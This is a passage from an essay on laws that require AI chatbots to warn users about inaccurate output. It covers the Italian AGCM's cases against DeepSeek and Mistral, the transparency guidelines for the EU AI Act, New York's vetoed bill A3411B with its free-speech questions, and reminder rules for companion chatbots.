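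DeepSeek's terms were much more informative. In them, the company admitted that output might contain errors or omissions, and told people with medical, legal or financial questions to consult professionals. But users had to scroll to the bottom of the home page and click a link under "Legal & Safety" to find the terms, which were only in English.

The AGCM argued that the terms could not make up for the missing warning, because people would see them only if they went looking. Italian consumer law forbids companies from leaving out information that people need for a commercial decision. The authority counted choosing DeepSeek over a competitor as such a decision, even though DeepSeek is free. It also pointed to decisions people might later make about their health or money because they mistakenly believed the answers were fully reliable. The authority never ruled on these allegations, but they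 are an unusually direct argument from a public body that a warning in an AI company's terms doesn't inform its users.

DeepSeek replied that its users were already sufficiently informed and that no AI company had found a way to eliminate hallucinations. In December 2025 the AGCM (2025) accepted binding commitments from DeepSeek and closed the case without finding an infringement. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out the commitments.

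| Place | Before the case | Under the commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Below the chat box | "Generated by AI, for reference only", in English | In Italian: the content is AI-generated, may contain inaccuracies, and users should always check it. Links to the terms |
| Sign-up page | No warning about hallucinations | The same message, before the "Register" button |
| Answers on sensitive subjects, such as medicine, law and finance | "This response is AI generated, for reference only", in English | In Italian: AI generated this answer, so check its accuracy |
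| Terms | In English, linked from the bottom of the home page | In Italian, linked from the sign-up page and the chat |

The authority called the new line below the chat box effective because of its wording, language, visual prominence and link to the terms. It singled out the word "always" and the explicit mention of inaccuracies. The decision cites no test of whether Italian users notice the line or check more answers because of it, and experiments with similar lines have had mixed results.

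DeepSeek also promised to reduce hallucinations through cleaner training data, further training and access to current sources, without setting a target. The AGCM welcomed this promise but said the notices alone met its objection. If DeepSeek breaks its commitments, the authority can fine it €10,000 to €10 million. For repeated breaches, it can suspend the company's business for up to 30 days.

AGCOM's *Delibera 307/25/CONS* (2025) reproduces the opening allegations against Mistral, which were that its chat windows had no warning about hallucinations. Mistral answered that everyone knows AI systems hallucinate. It added that its help centre had a page on the subject, that a pop-up led people to the terms when they first used its chatbot, Le Chat, and that the chatbot's answers generally included advice to check where necessary. The AGCM (2026) closed this case with commitments too, so it did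 not decide whether common knowledge, or a pop-up linking to the terms, would have been enough.

On the web, Le Chat must now display a line in Italian saying that it can make mistakes and telling users to check the answers. The phone app has less room, so its line mentions only possible errors and links to more information. The authority praised both versions for clearly inviting users to check the answers, but app users see that invitation only if they follow the link.

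NOVA AI agreed to explain that it provides a single interface to several chatbots and does not combine or process their answers, according to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026). A user who thought it compared the chatbots' answers might have trusted it more than any single chatbot.

The two Italian authorities also disagreed about who should handle such cases. AGCOM, which enforces the EU's Digital Services Act in Italy, argued that DeepSeek works as a search engine and falls under that law. To test this, AGCM officials typed "Hi, how are you?" in Italian. Google returned results about a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek replied that it was well and asked how they were. AGCOM reserved the right to act separately, so chatbot companies may have to satisfy both authorities.

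The decisions don't bind other companies, as the advertising lawyers' network GALA notes about DeepSeek's, but they suggest what would satisfy the AGCM. Mistral's line on the web is almost the same as the label in Winters's chats, so an Italian translation of that label might well pass. DeepSeek's extra notice on medical answers goes further. A similar notice would have appeared with every medical answer Winters received, including the correct ones as well as ChatGPT's reply about his groin.

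### What the EU's AI Act requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI. Companies must give this information clearly, no later than a person's first interaction with the system. The article also covers machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, notices about emotion recognition, and labels on deepfakes and some published texts.

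The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

In paragraph 38, the Commission rejects disclosure that appears only in terms and conditions, behind a web address or in documentation. Such text may add to a notice in the product but can't replace it. The Commission also considers it insufficient to call a chatbot an "assistant", or to write "Services on this website use AI" on a site that offers many services. It suggests a plain banner or an opening message, with a permanent label near the chat box where the risk justifies it.

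Paragraph 39 asks companies to fit notices to their setting and audience, partly to avoid habituation, which the Commission calls "banner blindness". Under paragraph 40, one prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough. Periodic reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, including:

- systems that deal with children, elderly people or people with disabilities
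- long conversations in which users may be distressed or at risk of addiction-like behaviour
- financial, legal and health advice
- AI companions, to which people may become attached

These paragraphs are about telling people that they are dealing with AI, not how often it is wrong. The Commission says the duty is meant to help people make informed decisions about output, avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust. But a notice that reads "You are interacting with an AI system" would meet the duty without mentioning errors. In Europe, someone like Winters might see that notice repeatedly while asking about his health and never see a warning that the answers could be wrong.

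A company doesn't have to give the notice if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they were dealing with AI. The Commission gives the example of diagnostic tools that only trained health professionals can use. A radiologist who knows that such a tool is AI may still need to know how often it misses tumours.

For products open to the general public, the Commission would apply this exception only where there is "almost no doubt left", and not where users include vulnerable people for whom it is less obvious that they are interacting with an AI. This narrow reading protects people who could mistake a realistic voice or avatar for a human. Most adults using an ordinary chatbot will already know without the notice that it is an AI, as nearly everyone in the British persuasion experiment did.

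A European duty to warn about errors is more likely to come from consumer law. According to the guidelines, the AI Act leaves in place the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which prohibits misleading omissions about a product's main characteristics. The Italian authority relied on national rules of this kind. Regulators elsewhere in the EU could make the same argument, but the directive does not specify what a chatbot must say about its mistakes.

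### New York's bill on inaccurate output

New York lawmakers tried to require AI accuracy warnings, but Governor Hochul vetoed the bill. Assembly member Clyde Vanel and Senator Kirsten Gonzalez had introduced it after Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations in 2024 against several state lawmakers, including both of them (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*).

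Under the final version, A3411B, the owner, licensee or operator of a generative AI system had to "clearly and conspicuously display a notice" on its interface that the output may be inaccurate. The text, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), set a penalty of up to $1,000 for each user who did not get the notice. A company that failed to notify 100,000 users could therefore have faced a penalty of:

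100,000 × $1,000 = $100 million

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 January 2026 and the Senate passed it on 9 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Assembly Bill 3411*. Few legislators voted against it. They had already narrowed it considerably, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026). The original version set a penalty of $25,000 and required a warning that would "consistently apprise" users that output might be inaccurate or inappropriate.

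The bill would have changed little for ChatGPT, which already displays such a line. But Campbell reports that Grok's warning is in its terms and not on the screen where people type their questions, so the bill would have forced the company to move the warning to where users could see it.

Business groups asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill. In *Veto Request on NY A3411* (2026), CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, warned that too many alerts lead people to ignore them, and that providers of voice systems might have to play a warning before every reply. The second objection was out of date when CCIA wrote on 25 August, because it depended on the phrase "consistently apprise", which legislators had already removed. The mistake is understandable, because the official summary in the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A3411B* (2025) still used the phrase to describe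 the final version.

The evidence for alert fatigue was also weaker than CCIA implied in its letter. CCIA cited the German cookie experiments, which did not vary how many notices people saw. Habituation is a real problem for a permanent line under a chat box, so the line will probably have little effect, but that doesn't justify leaving the warning in the terms.

The Business Council's *S934-A (Gonzalez) / A3411-B (Vanel)* makes a better argument about scope. The bill covered every generative AI system, including tools for drawing pictures or writing fiction, where accuracy may not apply. It also covered tools that companies use only internally. The Business Council wrote that these typically pose no risk to consumers. But a nurse who trusts a hospital's internal chatbot could pass its mistake on to a patient.

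The Business Council recommended as a model a Colorado provision that requires no notice when it would be obvious to a reasonable person that they are dealing with AI. That exception suits Colorado's rule, which is about disclosing that a system is AI. It would defeat the purpose of a law about warning users of errors, because ChatGPT users can already tell that it is AI, so OpenAI would not have to warn them that it makes mistakes.

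Hochul announced her veto on 20 November 2026. She wrote that she supported "thoughtful, smart guardrails on AI", but that the bill took "an inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" and could raise constitutional and practical problems. She was mainly concerned that it would apply to artistic or expressive content that nobody intends as fact. Vanel hopes to negotiate a compromise in 2027. A bill limited to systems that answer factual questions for the public would address much of her objection.

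### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to make people say things, as well as its power to silence them. Trade groups have objected that several kinds of warning are "compelled speech", the legal term for speech the government requires. NetChoice makes this objection to an earlier version of the AI bill in its *Letter of Opposition to New York A3411-A*, and to warning labels on social media in its *Veto Request letter to Gov. Hochul on S. 4505*.

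Courts apply a more lenient test when a state requires a business to give customers facts about what it is selling. The test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still have to pay court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this. Under *Zauderer*, a required notice is generally constitutional if:

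1. it contains purely factual and uncontroversial information about the goods or services
2. it is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception
3. it is not unjustified or unduly burdensome

If a notice in commercial speech does not qualify for this test, the state usually has to meet a harder one by showing that the notice directly serves a substantial interest and restricts speech no more than necessary. Courts can be even stricter when the speech is not commercial.

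A New York case shows how the lenient test works. When businesses use customers' personal data to set individual prices, the state requires them to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The National Retail Federation sued, and Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case in October 2025. He wrote that the disclosure is "necessarily accurate" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025), since businesses have to display it only when it is true of the price. He also found that it reasonably serves the state's interest in helping consumers understand prices, according to *Court rejects retailers bid to block New York surveillance pricing law* (Dabo, 2025).

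The retailers appealed. WLF's *National Retail Federation v. James* (2026) argues that Rakoff applied the wrong test and that New York did not show that such pricing harms the public. The privacy group EPIC (2026) filed a brief defending the law.

The notice in A3411B seems likely to pass the first part of the *Zauderer* test on a general chatbot. The warning that output "may be inaccurate" is factual, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft say much the same in their own terms. The notice is also short, so displaying it would be a small burden. The bill was more vulnerable where it covered products such as a tool for illustrating children's stories. A state would struggle to explain how warning that a picture of a dragon may be inaccurate prevents deception, and a court might treat the picture as artistic expression rather than as part of a sale.

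The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) told New York Governor Kathy Hochul that courts allow mandatory warnings only where the science is "absolute and incontrovertible", as with cigarettes. This overstates the law, since Judge Jed Rakoff upheld a notice that involved no science. CCIA cited articles from a digital rights group, a technology blog and a think tank for its constitutional argument, but no court rulings.

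The test makes more informative warnings harder to require. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit rejected California's cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because most of the agencies that had studied the chemical disagreed with the claim that the warning relied on. A notice that about one in six of a chatbot's medical answers may be harmful would invite a similar dispute, because the physicians who produced that figure rarely agreed on which answers were harmful. American lawmakers are therefore safest when they require a statement that nobody disputes, such as "may be inaccurate", which is undisputed partly because it tells people so little.

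### Reminders on companion chatbots

New York adopted a notice for companion chatbots, but it tells users what the chatbot is rather than how accurate it is. California has a similar law, and China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025. The table compares the two enacted state laws with the Chinese draft.

| Rule | Who gets the notice | When | What it tells them |
|---|---|---|---|
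| New York, in force since November 2025 | All users of AI companions | At the start, then at least every three hours of continuing use | They are not communicating with a human |
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Users who could reasonably mistake the chatbot for a human | No fixed interval | The chatbot is AI, not human |
| California's SB 243, extra rule for minors | Users the company knows are under 18 | At least every three hours of continuing use | The chatbot is AI, and they should take a break |
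| China's draft of December 2025 | All users of human-like AI services | At first use, at a new login and when they show signs of dependence | The content comes from AI |
| China's draft, extra rule for long use | All users of human-like AI services | After two hours of continuous use | They should pause |

Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for two and a half hours every evening would see New York's opening notice but never its three-hour reminder. The Chinese draft would require the company to prompt that person to pause each time. Both limits apply to continuous use, but the dependence that Winters's lawyers describe developed over months. A user can become very attached to a chatbot through short conversations without reaching either limit.

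Of the three, only the Chinese draft ties a reminder to signs of dependence. That brings it closer to a just-in-time warning, but it also requires companies to monitor private conversations for signs of emotional trouble. California's reminder for minors includes a suggested action, which seems more promising than just repeating that the chatbot is AI, since such labels did little in experiments.

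Laws that require frequent reminders can also face free-speech challenges. A Colorado law gave social media companies two ways to warn minors. One was a pop-up every 30 minutes for those who used a platform for more than an hour a day or late at night. MediaPost's *Tech Group Fights Colorado Law Mandating Social Media Warnings* reports that NetChoice asked a court to block the law, arguing that both options violated the First Amendment.

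New York has started to restrict AI products for children, which can protect those who would never read a notice. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) describes a law that makes companies block harmful features for users under 18, including chatbots that pretend to be a friend. *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (Willard and Campbell, 2026) reports that Hochul signed a five-year ban on toys powered by AI chatbots four days after announcing her veto of the accuracy notice.
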